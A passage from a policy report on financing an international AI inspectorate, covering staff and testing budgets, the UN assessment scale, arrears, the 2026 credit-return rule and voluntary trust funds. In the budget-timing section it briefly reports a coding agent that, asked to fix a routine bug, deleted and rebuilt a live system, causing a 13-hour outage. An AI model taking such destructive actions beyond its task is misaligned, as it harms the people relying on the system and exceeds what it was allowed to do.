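The total is just above the bottom of Curl's range for enforcing standards. It is probably an underestimate because it omits research grants, translation, legal disputes and the cost of setting up the organisation. The British institute spends about 50% more than this total, and it doesn't send inspectors abroad. A founding conference that planned on $60 million a year should expect to ask for more.

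### When the money is needed

Salaries and facilities account for $47.5 million of the illustrative budget, or 83%. The body must pay these costs every month, regardless of how many models developers release. If funding arrives late, engineers with better offers will leave and the secure network will become vulnerable without maintenance. Assessed contributions suit these costs best, because members owe them every year even if they object to an inspection's findings.

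Testing and travel costs grow with the number of developers. On the assumptions above, each extra developer adds $800,000 a year to test two models and $192,000 for visits, or almost $1 million in total. Curl estimates that around 40 companies develop the most capable models. Covering 40 developers instead of ten would add about $30 million a year. The body would also have to hire more staff, because 150 people could hardly do four times the work.

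A fee for each tested model, or a levy tied to the size of the industry, would bring in more money as testing increased. Members could also raise their dues, but they would have to agree on the increase while models were already waiting to be tested. The body should not rely on fees to pay its permanent staff, because fee income would fall in a year with few releases and it would have to dismiss evaluators it needed the next year.

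AI incidents can happen at any point in the budget year. In December 2025, according to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was asked to fix a routine bug but deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. An international investigation of something worse might need 40 outside specialists for 60 working days. At $2,000 a day each, they would cost $4.8 million, more than half the illustrative annual computing budget.

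An oversight body would do better to keep this money in reserve than to ask for it after an incident. Asking would take weeks, and the state or company under suspicion might be among those it had to ask. Donors could fill the reserve at the start, because a single gift would be enough, but members would need to agree in advance on who would refill it. Otherwise the reserve could be empty when a second incident happened in the same year.

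However, a reserve covers only the extra work. Investigators on call must also be paid between incidents. Britain's 2026 budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. That is about $53 million at Curl's exchange rate, almost as much as the illustrative body would cost in a year, though the British money may have to last several years. An international body with a similar standing team would need larger dues as well as a reserve.

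### Politics may be the tighter limit

Curl doubts that money is the main obstacle to enforcing standards. He thinks overseers could make the job manageable by concentrating on the companies with the most capable models, or on the specialised chips those models need. But Japanese, Dutch and American firms dominate the supply of AI hardware, and their governments have little reason to give an international body control over it. He asks why a country that can set standards and restrict exports with a few allies would defer to such a body.

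The figures support him. The illustrative body would cost less than 2% of the UN's regular budget for 2026, and the extra £120 million for the British institute would fund it for more than two years. Any large economy could afford it alone. The United States has a much larger AI industry than Britain but gives its own testing centre one-eighth as much, so the difference must be a matter of choice.

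A larger budget would not necessarily make the American centre a better overseer either. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House could suppress a finding whether the centre had $10 million or $100 million.

Money could still remove some political objections. Curl lists fear of leaks of sensitive information among the barriers to international bodies, and the $10 million for secure facilities is meant to reduce that risk. A government worried about stolen trade secrets might admit inspectors who can show that they protect what they learn, but better security would not persuade a government that objects to foreign inspectors in principle.

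## How a compulsory bill is divided among states

The UN divides its costs among members mainly by national income, with discounts for poorer states and a cap on the largest payer's share, and several agencies use the same percentages. The UN's shipping agency charges mostly by the size of each member's merchant fleet. The founders of an AI body could choose either method or combine them.

### The UN's formula

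The General Assembly normally fixes the scale for three years at a time. The current version, in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), covers 2025 to 2027. The UN Committee on Contributions' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) gives more detail on the method, which has six steps:

1. UN statisticians estimate each member's gross national income, which is everything its residents earn at home and abroad. They convert it into dollars, usually at market exchange rates, and average it over three years and over six. They run the formula on both averages and take the midpoint.
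2. They reduce the income of indebted developing countries by 12.5% of their foreign debt, on the assumption that a country repays its debt over eight years.
3. They give a discount to members whose income per head is below the average for all members. The discount would be 80% for a country with no income and shrinks to nothing as income per head approaches the average. Members above the average pay for it through a surcharge.
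4. They raise any share below 0.001% to that floor.
5. They limit the share of each "least developed country", a category the UN reserves for very poor and vulnerable economies, to 0.01%.
6. They limit the largest share to 22%, and other members make up the difference.

A country of 100 million people might have a national income of $500 billion and foreign debt of $160 billion. The debt adjustment removes $20 billion, which leaves $480 billion, or $4,800 per person. In the Committee's six-year calculation, the average for all members was $11,473, so this country is 58% below it. Its discount is 80% of that 58%, or about 47%, and the UN bills it as if it earned $257 billion. A rich country that also earned $500 billion would get no discount, and a 13.6% surcharge would mean it was billed as if it earned $568 billion, more than twice as much as the poorer country.

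Committee members disagree about much of this. The debt adjustment uses an eight-year repayment period that dates from 1986, but the recent average was about 9.5 years. The adjustment also counts what private companies owe. Some members object that companies borrow to grow, so their debts are not a sign of poverty. Others reply that a formula that counts private income should count private debt too.

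The low-income discount shifts about 7.9 percentage points of the scale, more than any other step. Of the 133 countries that receive it, 106 are middle-income, because the UN's threshold, which is the average income per head, is more than ten times the World Bank's line for a low-income country (about $1,000). A country whose income rises just past the UN's threshold loses the rest of its discount and starts paying the surcharge, so a small gain in income can increase its bill by more than an eighth.

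Most members above the threshold pay about 30% more than their share of world income. One proposal would limit the excess to 20%, but the UN Committee on Contributions has agreed only to study it further.

The 22% ceiling benefits only the United States, whose share would otherwise be at least 25.3%. The ceiling is hard to justify by capacity to pay, but it limits the damage to the budget if the largest payer defaults.

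The Assembly's budget committee approved the current scale by 151 to 5 after Russia unexpectedly asked for a vote, according to the United Nations. In a debate on the formula, a delegate whose country's share had quadrupled in 15 years complained of "a constant shifting of financial burdens to developing countries", the United Nations reported. Yet members have kept the same basic method since the scale for 2001–2003, perhaps because any change would make some of them pay more. An AI body that adopted the UN scale would have its faults but would not need to negotiate a new formula.

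### A $100 million bill

The illustrative inspectorate of 150 staff would cost at least $57 million a year, so a body with wider duties could easily need $100 million. If that $100 million were divided on the UN scale, the United States (22.000%), China (20.004%), Japan (6.930%), Germany (5.692%) and the United Kingdom (3.991%) would owe the most, $58.6 million in total. The 28 states assessed at the minimum rate would owe $1,000 each, or $28,000 together, which is less than the $48,000 cost of one inspection visit to a developer.

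If the body had its own treaty, the United States could stay out. The remaining members account for 78% of the scale, so each would have to pay about 28% more to raise the full $100 million.

| Payer | All UN members join | US stays out, all other shares rise equally | US stays out, China held at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $22.0 million | – | – |
| China | $20.0 million | $25.6 million | $22.0 million |
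| Japan | $6.9 million | $8.9 million | $9.3 million |
| Germany | $5.7 million | $7.3 million | $7.7 million |
| United Kingdom | $4.0 million | $5.1 million | $5.4 million |
| A state at the floor | $1,000 | $1,282 | $1,345 |

With equal increases, China would pay 25.6%, well above the ceiling that now limits the United States' share. Bangladesh and seven other least developed countries would also exceed their ceiling of 0.01%, though only by about $2,800 each. If members capped China's share at 22%, Japan would owe $2.4 million a year more than if the United States had joined. Japan's finance ministry might reasonably object to paying more because the United States refused to join.

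Members could instead cut the budget to $78 million and keep each member's bill unchanged. But salaries and secure facilities made up 83% of the illustrative inspectorate's budget. If the larger body's budget had similar proportions, a 22% cut would eliminate its testing and travel and still leave too little money for staff.

So one absence would force members to renegotiate the ceiling, the budget or each other's bills, probably while arguing about whether to go ahead without the absent state. Founders could avoid some of this by writing a rule for missing members into the treaty. For example, the rule could let each member's bill rise by at most 10% to cover an absence and cut the budget by any remaining shortfall.

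Agencies that borrow the UN scale already make small corrections to it. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) charges the United States 22% and China 20.006%, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). China's share is 0.002 percentage points higher than at the UN, presumably because the two memberships differ slightly. The UN's migration agency (IOM) has "fully equated" its scale with the UN's since 2009, according to an IOM budget paper (2024). Neither case is much help in predicting the effect of losing a member that owes 22%.

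### Charging members for their stake

Curl argues that governments accept compulsory dues more readily when the amount reflects what they get from the organisation. He imagines applying this to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, by charging each member according to its share of the staff. Italy supplies 16.1% of the staff and Germany 9.3%, so Italy would pay more despite its smaller economy. Such a rule would give governments a financial reason to interfere in hiring, so Curl would cap each member's dues and insist on hiring by merit.

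The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping safety and pollution, has used a key of this kind for decades. Under the formula in IMO's *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1991), members share 2.94% of the bill equally and divide 12.5% of the remainder according to bands based on their UN percentages. The rest, about 85% of the total, depends on the tonnage of ships registered in each country. Members may have changed the details since 1991, but IMO still tells prospective members that their dues will depend "primarily" on the size of their merchant fleets.

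The resulting shares can differ greatly from those on the UN scale. Liberia owed £5.5 million, almost 15%, of the IMO's £37.5 million budget for 2025, according to Maritimafrica's *Liberia Settles Fully it 2025 IMO Dues*. At its UN rate of 0.001%, it would have owed £375.

Liberia has the world's largest ship register, with nearly 300 million gross tons in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Retains Crown As World's Largest Shipping Registry*. Its register is "open", so foreign owners can sail their ships under the Liberian flag. They pay Liberia to do so, which gives it shipping income to put towards its IMO dues. The IMO collected 99.10% of its assessed contributions for 2025, according to its *Financial Report and Audited Financial Statements*. The link between dues and shipping income may have helped, but the IMO's modest budget and the threat of losing a vote may have helped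 too.

Tonnage is still a questionable measure of who benefits from safe shipping. A country that imports most of its food by sea has a large stake in safe shipping, but it pays mainly for the ships on its own register. If its shipowners register their vessels in Liberia, Liberia owes most of the dues for those ships.

The World Trade Organization, another of Curl's examples, charges members by their share of international trade. Statisticians can check a country's trade figures against its partners' records, because one country's exports are another's imports. But this method produces high bills for trading hubs such as Singapore, where many goods only pass through.

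The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lets governments choose their own share. Members agree on the value of a contribution unit, and each government then decides how many units to pay, from a small fraction of one to several dozen. Its choice becomes a binding debt. No government can complain that a formula treated it unfairly, but a rich one can free ride by choosing fewer units than it could afford. If an AI body needed 200 units of $500,000 each and members chose only 150, it would have to raise the unit to about $667,000 or manage with $75 million instead of $100 million.

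### Three possible keys for AI

An AI body could charge states by national income, by the computing power installed in each country or by the revenue of AI developers based there. The last two follow Curl's principle, but a country's "stake" could mean either what it gains from oversight or how much work it creates for inspectors. A country without an AI industry would gain if inspectors prevented an accident that could have crossed its border. A country with ten leading developers would gain too, and it would also create most of the inspectors' work. Charging by computing power or revenue makes countries pay for the work they create, which is only loosely related to what they gain.

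The table below divides $100 million under each key. The national income column uses the real UN scale. The computing power and revenue columns use illustrative shares rather than measured ones, chosen to reflect an American lead in both, with China a distant second.

| Payer | National income (UN scale) | Computing power (assumed) | Developers' revenue (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $22.0 million | $70 million | $85 million |
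| China | $20.0 million | $15 million | $10 million |
| Germany | $5.7 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $0.6 million | $2 million | $0.1 million |
| Everyone else | $51.7 million | $11.5 million | $4.4 million |

On these assumptions, the United States would pay more than three times as much under a computing key and almost four times as much under a revenue key. The Emirates would pay more under a computing key if they hosted data centres for foreign companies, but less under a revenue key, because the companies' income would count elsewhere. China and Germany would pay less under both. Most governments would therefore have a financial reason to prefer an AI key, but the United States would have another reason to stay out.

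If it did stay out, members using the revenue key would have to cover $85 million, and their bills would rise almost sevenfold. The shipping agency has less of this problem because ships are spread more evenly among its members. The ten largest flag states together account for about 70% of the world fleet, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). On the figures assumed here, one country would have as large a share of the world's AI computing power as those ten states have of its shipping.

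A 22% ceiling would not fix the revenue key, because countries' bills would no longer reflect their stake in AI. The United States would pay $22 million, and once the shortfall was divided among the other members, China would reach the ceiling too. The remaining $56 million would fall on countries that together have only 5% of the industry's revenue. Germany would owe $5.6 million, almost exactly what it would owe on the UN scale.

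A blend would be less extreme. If half the bill were based on national income and half on computing power, the United States would owe $46 million, China $17.5 million, Germany $3.6 million and the Emirates $1.3 million. Almost half the budget would still depend on the United States.

### How governments could game each key

The General Assembly requires its experts to prepare the scale "strictly on the basis of reliable, verifiable and comparable data". In theory, the best guide to capacity to pay is national disposable income, which includes money that migrants send home. But only 65 members had supplied figures for 2022 by the time the UN Committee on Contributions met in June 2024, so the UN continues to use gross national income. Any formula for dividing the cost of AI oversight would have to use data that meet the same standard.

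National income is harder for governments to manipulate than the alternatives. A government could understate its growth to save on UN dues, but doing so would also alarm investors and lenders. Exchange rates are a bigger problem because they can distort incomes when converted to dollars. The Committee checked the rates of seven countries whose dollar incomes looked distorted, and decided to replace the market rate for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela. An AI body that copied the finished scale would benefit from these checks without paying for them.

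Computing power is harder to count. Chips differ in speed, and members would need to agree on how many old chips equal a new one. They would also have to decide whether a data centre in the Emirates that runs an American company's models counts as Emirati or American. The 1991 shipping formula takes tonnage from Lloyd's Register, a published list of the world's ships, but there is no official world register of AI chips. Governments might also refuse to declare military computing.

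A computing key would give governments a reason to under-declare their computing power, and an inspectorate needs honest declarations to know where to look. But the saving would be small. If the United States hid a tenth of its computing power, its share in the example would fall from 70% to 67.7%, saving it about $2.3 million. A large data centre costs far more than that, so a government that hid one would probably be doing so to protect a secret rather than to reduce its dues.

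One advantage of using revenue is that auditors already check companies' accounts. But companies can choose where to book their sales, and a firm that sells AI as part of its office software could attribute almost any share of the price to AI. Revenue is also a poor guide to risk. A developer that gives away a powerful model may earn little from it, so its home country would owe little for a model that is a high priority for inspection.

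National income is therefore the safest basis for most of the bill, even though it does not reflect who builds AI. Members could add a small part based on computing power once inspectors had reliable figures for it. If that part were a fifth of the bill, the United States would owe about $32 million on the assumptions above. That is $10 million more than it would owe on the UN scale, and it might not accept the increase. The ceiling it already has on its UN share suggests that it would ask for something in return.

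### Whether paying more should buy more votes

Large contributors have good reason to ask for more votes in return for their money. Under the current UN scale, the 129 members with the smallest shares make up two-thirds of the membership but together pay about 1.7% of the bill. If every member voted, those 129 could in principle pass a $100 million budget and leave the other 64 to pay about $98 million of it.

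Giving votes in proportion to dues would create a worse problem for an inspectorate. Under the computing key, the United States would hold 70% of the votes in a body that mainly inspected American companies, so it could decide which companies were visited and what happened to the inspectors' findings. Under the national income key, it would hold only 22%, but the United States and China together could still defeat any proposal that needed two-thirds of the votes.

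Curl recommends separating votes from dues so that developing countries have a real say, and notes that CERN gives each member one vote whatever it pays. In *And we want the IMO to solve climate change?*, Hemmings reports that the six largest flag states hold more than half the world's shipping tonnage but account for 0.5% of its economic output. Hemmings, who works for the campaign group Transport & Environment, argues that basing both funding and governance on tonnage has hampered the IMO's response to climate change. He is a critic of the industry, and his figures don't prove that dues influenced any particular decision. Still, when countries are charged for hosting an industry, the biggest payers are governments that profit from it.

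Members could limit the extra influence to the budget. They might require a budget to win the support of two-thirds of members and of members who together pay at least half of the dues. On the UN scale, the United States and China pay 42% between them, so they could not block a budget together, and even with Japan they would fall just short. The rule would give large payers some protection against a majority that spends their money, while decisions about whom to inspect and what to publish would stay outside the weighted vote. It would work only if dues were spread fairly evenly, since a member that paid 70% of them could veto every budget alone.

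## What happens when states pay late or not at all

The United States owed the UN's regular budget about $767 million for 2026, according to The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026). It paid $725 million in mid-September, but this went towards its 2025 bill, according to Exame's *EUA reabrem cofres para a ONU, mas cobram reformas* (2026). Meanwhile, the UN used up its reserves and cut its spending, and the United States faced no penalty until its debt approached two years' dues.

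### From the invoice to the hiring freeze

In 2026 only 55 of the 193 UN members paid their bills within the 30 days allowed, according to *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). By the end of April, 106 had paid in full, which was good compared with the previous 20 years.

Many late payers eventually pay. China settled its 2025 bill on 29 October, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). A member that pays in late October owes nothing at the end of the year, but the UN must cover almost ten months of salaries without its money. When that member owes a fifth of the budget, the delay alone can cause a cash shortage.

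The UN first covers a shortage from its Working Capital Fund, which members pay into for this purpose, and then from a second reserve called the Special Account. The UN (2025) reported that by October 2025 it had borrowed everything in the fund and expected to start on the Special Account that month. Its only other fallback was spare cash from closed war crimes tribunals. Slides from the UN (2025) put its combined cash, including what it had borrowed, at $543 million at the end of September, which was less than two months of regular spending. It began 2026 with no reserves, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026).

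The UN also slows its spending. In 2025 it froze hiring and reduced some services, according to Global Issues' *UN faces deepening financial crisis, urges members to pay up* (2025). Officials give priority to legal obligations such as salaries, contracts and leases, so they mainly cut spending that the UN has not yet committed to. An AI inspectorate that followed the same order would keep paying its inspectors but cut their travel.

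### The rule on returned credits

Until June 2026, a UN rule made these shortages worse. If the UN spent less than its approved budget, it had to credit the difference to members, who could deduct it from later bills. This applied even when the UN had underspent because members had not paid.

Suppose a body has a budget of $100 million a year and a member that owes 22% never pays. The body collects $78 million, spends it all and has "underspent" its budget by $22 million. It must then credit that $22 million to all its members according to their shares. The members that paid get $17.2 million off their next bills, so the following year they pay only $60.8 million. The underspending grows to $39.2 million, which the body must also credit to its members.

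| Year | Cash collected under the old rule | Cash collected if no unpaid money is credited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $78.0 million | $78.0 million |
| 2 | $60.8 million | $78.0 million |
| 3 | $47.5 million | $78.0 million |

The member that caused the shortage also gets a credit, so not paying reduces its debt by $4.8 million in the first year. At the UN, the decline was slower than in this example because credits took longer to reach members.

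Chandramouli Ramanathan, the UN's Controller (its chief finance officer), said the UN would have had to give up $225 million of peacekeeping money in July 2026, $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027 and another $900 million of peacekeeping money in July 2027 (Xinhua, *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*, 2026). These sums add up to about $1.5 billion.

On 30 June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule on returning credits for a four-year trial. Under the UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026), members still get back money the UN received but did not spend, income above the budgeted amount, and sums it set aside for earlier commitments and then cancelled. If a member has arrears, its credits reduce its debt. The UN does not return credits that resulted from non-payment, but records them in a separate "memorandum account" for each member that did not pay in full.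 According to the UN, Ramanathan expected it to return about $320 million over the following 12 months instead of $1.5 billion.

Under the resolution, the trial begins with the peacekeeping bills of July 2026. Xinhua gives the starting date as 1 July 2027, but the resolution's date fits better with Ramanathan's claim that the change saved money in July 2026. Members will decide during the 2028–29 Assembly session whether to continue the trial.

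The memorandum accounts are "for informational purposes only", so they impose no new penalty. Under the resolution, officials must also record separately any payments that "external financial constraints" prevented. Russia's delegate said this covered sanctions that block bank transfers. An AI body should write the new rule into its founding treaty, but the rule only stops a default from shrinking later income, so the body in the example above is still $22 million short every year.

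### The crisis of 2025 and 2026

In December, before members approved a reduced budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, Guterres told them that arrears were so large that the UN would be short of cash whatever they decided. A smaller budget reduces the UN's planned spending, but it also reduces every member's bill, so the UN collects less from the members that pay.

In January Guterres sent members a letter warning that the UN could run out of cash by July unless they all paid in full or changed its financial rules, as CTV News' *Guterres warns of UN's imminent financial collapse* reported. Some members, which the letter did not name, had formally announced that they would not pay certain dues, according to The Citizen's *UN chief warns of looming financial crisis as unpaid dues threaten operations*. UN officials said the United States owed $2.19 billion to the regular budget and about $2.4 billion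 for peacekeeping, according to Chronicle.lu's *Guterres warns of UN's imminent financial collapse*.

| Date | Unpaid regular budget dues | Who owed them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | $1.87 billion | 57 members; the United States owed $1.5 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | $1.57 billion, a year-end record | Mostly the United States |
| 30 April 2026 | $2.8 billion | United States $2.04 billion, China $429 million, Japan $152 million |
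| 30 September 2026 | $1.46 billion | 52 members; one owed more than 90% |

The April figure is the highest because the UN had just sent out its bills for 2026. It had collected $1.67 billion by then, 51.4% of the year's assessments, and expected to reach 91.1% by December. The September figures come from an Indian diplomat's speech, reported in Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

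The UN's cash lasted past July. The United States had paid $160 million in February, days after the Secretary-General's warning, having paid nothing in 2025. In May, officials expected the money to last until mid-August, and on 1 July Ramanathan said it would last until the end of August. By then the UN had collected 56% of the year's dues and was holding down spending to conserve cash, according to PassBlue's *We've prevented a crash, says UN controller about the organization's cash woes* (2026). Ramanathan promised to protect the September meeting of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments".

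China completed its payments on 1 September, and the United States paid $725 million two weeks later. News reports put China's payment at $641.4 million, but China had owed only $429 million in April, so that figure probably includes earlier instalments. The UN kept running until September partly by not doing work that members had approved, so these payments do not show that the January letter was a false alarm.

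Peacekeeping, which the UN bills separately, is in a worse position. Members owed $4.1 billion for it at the end of September 2026, up from $3.7 billion a year earlier. Two members owed about 88% of the total. Debts across the regular budget, peacekeeping and the tribunals had passed $6.5 billion by the middle of the year, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026).

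In October, Guterres proposed a 2027 budget that is $40.8 million smaller than the one for 2026 and abolishes or downgrades more posts, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026). Support for the Panel has to come from these "existing resources".

### How well Article 19 works

Small states pay to keep their arrears below Article 19's limit of two years' dues. At the February meeting that appointed the AI Panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get back under the limit, according to the United Nations.

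The United States did much the same on a larger scale. Its September payment cut its debt to the regular budget to $1.312 billion, and a UN spokesman said it was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*. At the 2026 rate of $767 million a year, the remaining debt is about 20 months of dues. Before the payment it was 32 months. (The official calculation also counts peacekeeping dues, so these figures are only a guide.)

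Article 19 may deserve more credit than it usually gets. A member can run up almost two years of debt without a penalty, but after that it must pay about as much as each new bill adds to stay under the limit. The United States paid $885 million to the regular budget in 2026, more than its bill for the year. In effect, the rule gives each member an interest-free loan of nearly two years' dues. For a member billed for 22% of the budget, that is up to 44% of a year's total.

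The United States probably had other reasons to pay besides the threat to its vote. In April the news site Devex obtained two American memos that made paying much of the 2026 dues conditional on nine reforms. According to Exame, the reforms included a less generous staff pension, no more business-class flights for middle and senior managers, and an end to single-donor trust funds in the Secretary-General's office, a demand aimed at a Chinese fund. The United States had used its arrears in the same way in 1999, through the Helms-Biden law. At a budget meeting in May, China's delegate objected to payments "with strings attached", the UN reported.

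The Assembly can also excuse members that cannot pay, and for its 2023–24 session it let Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia keep voting. Such waivers are humane and cost the UN little, because these states owe very small sums. The states whose defaults endanger the budget are too rich to qualify for a waiver.

A rich state may not mind losing its vote much. When the United States opposed the appointment of the AI Panel, it lost by 117 votes to 2, so being unable to vote would not have changed the result.

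### Leaving instead of paying

Penalties for arrears matter only to governments that want to remain members. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. The list included the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs and the IPCC, the climate panel that several proposals for AI bodies use as a model.

The financial effect depended on how each body raised its money. The department is part of the UN's own staff, so a state cannot withdraw from it separately. As long as the United States belongs to the UN, it owes 22% of the regular budget, including the department's share, and anything it withholds is added to its arrears. An organisation with its own treaty loses a departing member's dues once the withdrawal takes effect, though the member still owes its old debts. When a state stops giving to a body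 funded by voluntary contributions, the body loses that income and has no arrears to collect.

### Withholding services from members that don't pay

Some organisations take away more than a late payer's vote. At the World Trade Organization, a member more than a year behind cannot chair meetings and stops receiving formal documents. The longest-standing debtors also lose most training and technical help. These penalties can hurt a poor country that relies on the help, but they matter less to a large economy, which has its own trade lawyers and can get the documents from a friendly member. By March 2025, the United States was in the first category of debtors, those more than a year behind.

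An AI body could withhold other things, such as early access to its reports, jobs for a member's nationals or certificates for a member's companies. Certificates look the most promising. If other countries bought only certified models, American developers would lose sales when their government did not pay, which would give them a reason to lobby it to pay. But this would punish companies for a debt they did not incur, and it would work only if the certificate was worth having.

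Some services should continue even when a member is behind on its payments. If inspectors learned that a model was helping criminals attack hospitals, withholding the warning from a country in arrears would endanger its patients, and the attacks might spread to countries that had paid. Suspending inspections would be even less sensible, because a government that stopped paying to avoid scrutiny would get what it wanted.

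### Surviving a dispute with the largest payer

In 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites, had too small a reserve to cover an unpaid US contribution. By October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year, leaving €13.6 million unpaid, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The OPCW spent its entire €8 million reserve and was still missing a quarter of its annual budget of $91 million. Its new head told staff that operations would pause in December, including work in Syria partly funded by donors.

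There is no evidence that the United States fell behind on its OPCW dues to punish the organization for a finding, and it was behind on its dues to other organizations too. But the missing money would have hurt the OPCW's budget just as much if punishment had been the motive.

Suppose an AI inspectorate has a budget of $100 million, divided among states on the UN scale, and reports in March 2031 that an American company hid a serious accident. If the United States usually pays each year's dues in October of that year, it can immediately withhold its $22 million share for 2031. It has the same opportunity every year, and the inspectorate's director knows this when deciding whether to publish in March or wait until November, after the payment has arrived.

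The founders could reduce this pressure by requiring members to pay each year's dues six months before the year begins. The money for 2031 would already be in the bank when the report came out, and the first shortage would come in January 2032. A reserve of $44 million, twice the largest member's annual dues, would then cover the shortage until the end of 2033. Members could build this reserve by paying 11% extra for four years. Finance ministries would dislike paying early and leaving money idle, but the inspectorate would have almost three years after publication to settle the dispute or find other income.

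The treaty could also suspend a member's vote after one year of arrears instead of two, which would halve the amount a member could owe, interest-free, before losing its vote. It could also require that late payments go first to refilling the reserve. Otherwise members might be tempted to spend the money on new projects, leaving the inspectorate with a depleted reserve in the next dispute.

These measures would not help much if the largest payer never returned. By 2034 the remaining members would have to pay more or accept a smaller inspectorate. A reserve also could not make the American government admit inspectors.

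Protecting the inspectorate from conditions that look like ordinary management would be harder still. The American memos asked for cheaper pensions and fewer business-class flights, which are reasonable subjects for a large contributor to raise. A government angry about a report could make a similar-looking request for a longer review period before publication, or for fewer staff in the team that wrote it. If a majority of members agreed so that the government would resume paying its dues, the change would be lawful and the reserve would not prevent it.

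## How voluntary funding works and what donors gain from it

Voluntary contributions are gifts, so a government can stop making them without running up the debt it would by withholding dues. Many international bodies still depend mainly on them. Kristina Daugirdas reports in *Funding Global Governance* (2021) that, in the years before 2021, voluntary contributions made up more than 80% of the World Health Organization's funding and more than 97% of the International Organization for Migration's. Daugirdas sees advantages in voluntary funding because donors can act quickly in a crisis and their gifts can keep an organisation going when members withhold dues.

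### Four ways to collect gifts

The simplest arrangement is a single gift. In 1997 Ted Turner, the founder of the news channel CNN, pledged $1 billion to the UN. He originally meant the money to cover the American debt to the UN, according to *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024). Instead, it went through a new charity, the United Nations Foundation, which funds UN causes. A UN office with an advisory board, chaired by the Deputy Secretary-General, helps govern how the UN uses the money.

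A trust fund can take gifts from many donors over many years. An organisation opens an account separate from its regular budget and states what the money is for. Donors pay in when their budgets allow, and officials spend the money on the stated purpose and report back. A donor may also earmark its gift, so officials can spend it only on what the donor names.

In a pledging round, the organisation publishes a plan and its cost, then invites governments to a conference. Each government announces what it will give over the next few years, then usually pays in instalments as its parliament approves each year's budget. The organisation can use these pledges to forecast its income, but the forecast is accurate only if governments pay what they promised.

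A suggested scale is modelled on compulsory dues. The organisation calculates each state's fair share of the cost and asks it to pay that amount, but the state can pay more, less or nothing.

| Form | When the cash arrives | Who decides how to spend it | If a large donor leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gift | At once, or on dates the donor sets | Donor and recipient agree on the purpose | The work ends when the money runs out |
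| Trust fund | Whenever each donor pays | Members or officials, within the fund's purpose and any earmarks | The fund lives on its balance while officials look for new donors |
| Pledging round | In instalments after the conference | Often a board that includes donors | Later instalments stop, and the gap may last until the next round |
| Suggested scale | Usually once a year, if a state agrees to pay | Members, unless a state earmarks its gift | Officials can ask other states for more, but none has to pay it |

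The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which depends on gifts for about 95% of its income, has used a suggested scale of contributions to attract more donors and more unearmarked money. Daugirdas calls it the most sophisticated effort of its kind. She reports that it worked at first but by 2021 had been less successful for some years.

The number of donors is a poor measure of how well such a scale works. Suppose an AI monitoring office needed $20 million a year and requested it in the proportions of the UN scale of assessments. It would ask the United States for $4.4 million and each of the 28 states at the minimum rate for $200. If all 28 paid, the office would gain 28 donors but only $5,600, and a refusal by the United States would cost it almost 800 times that amount. The small contributions might still be worth having, because governments that pay something may take more interest in the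 results.

### The climate panel's shrinking trust fund

The IPCC, which reviews climate research for governments, relies on a trust fund and unpaid authors, much as the UN's AI Panel does. Most of the fund's money pays for representatives of developing countries to attend meetings. In 2025 donors gave 3.8 million Swiss francs and the IPCC spent 6.9 million, according to an IPCC fundraising paper (2026). The fund's balance fell from 17.8 million francs to 14.7 million that year.

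The United States gave the IPCC about $1.7 million a year under President Biden and nothing in the first half of 2025, according to Ekonomim's *İklim krizinin bilimsel hafızasını tutan IPCC, finansman kriziyle karşı karşıya*. Another $1.7 million would have covered a little under half of the panel's 2025 deficit. Spending had already exceeded donations in 2024, before the panel's biggest funder stopped paying.

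If gifts stayed at the 2025 level and the panel worked as planned, the fund would be empty by the end of 2028, before the current round of reports was complete.

| Year | Planned spending (million francs) | Gifts at the 2025 level | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| 2027 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 2028 | 7.6 | 3.8 | –0.1 |

The panel would have to stop sooner than the last row suggests, because its secretariat wants to keep 5 million francs for an orderly shutdown and the balance would drop below that in the second half of 2027.

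The IPCC also worked out what it could do with the donations it already receives. If it held every meeting online from 2027 and did no editing, translation or printing for the new reports, it could operate on 3.8 million francs a year and rebuild its balance. These cuts would mainly hurt people who need help to take part. A delegate from a poor country could still join by video, but she might have to follow a week of negotiations at night over a bad connection, and her colleagues at home might get no report in their own language.

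By the mid-year climate meetings in Bonn, the panel had received only 19% of its approved 2026 budget, PINA reported. Jim Skea, who chairs the panel, had warned members in March that the reports were at risk without more money. He was calmer with journalists, telling them he had no "existential angst" about the finances for now, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Both statements are defensible, because the fund had 14.7 million francs in the bank and was not about to close, but a warning would have been useless after the money ran out.

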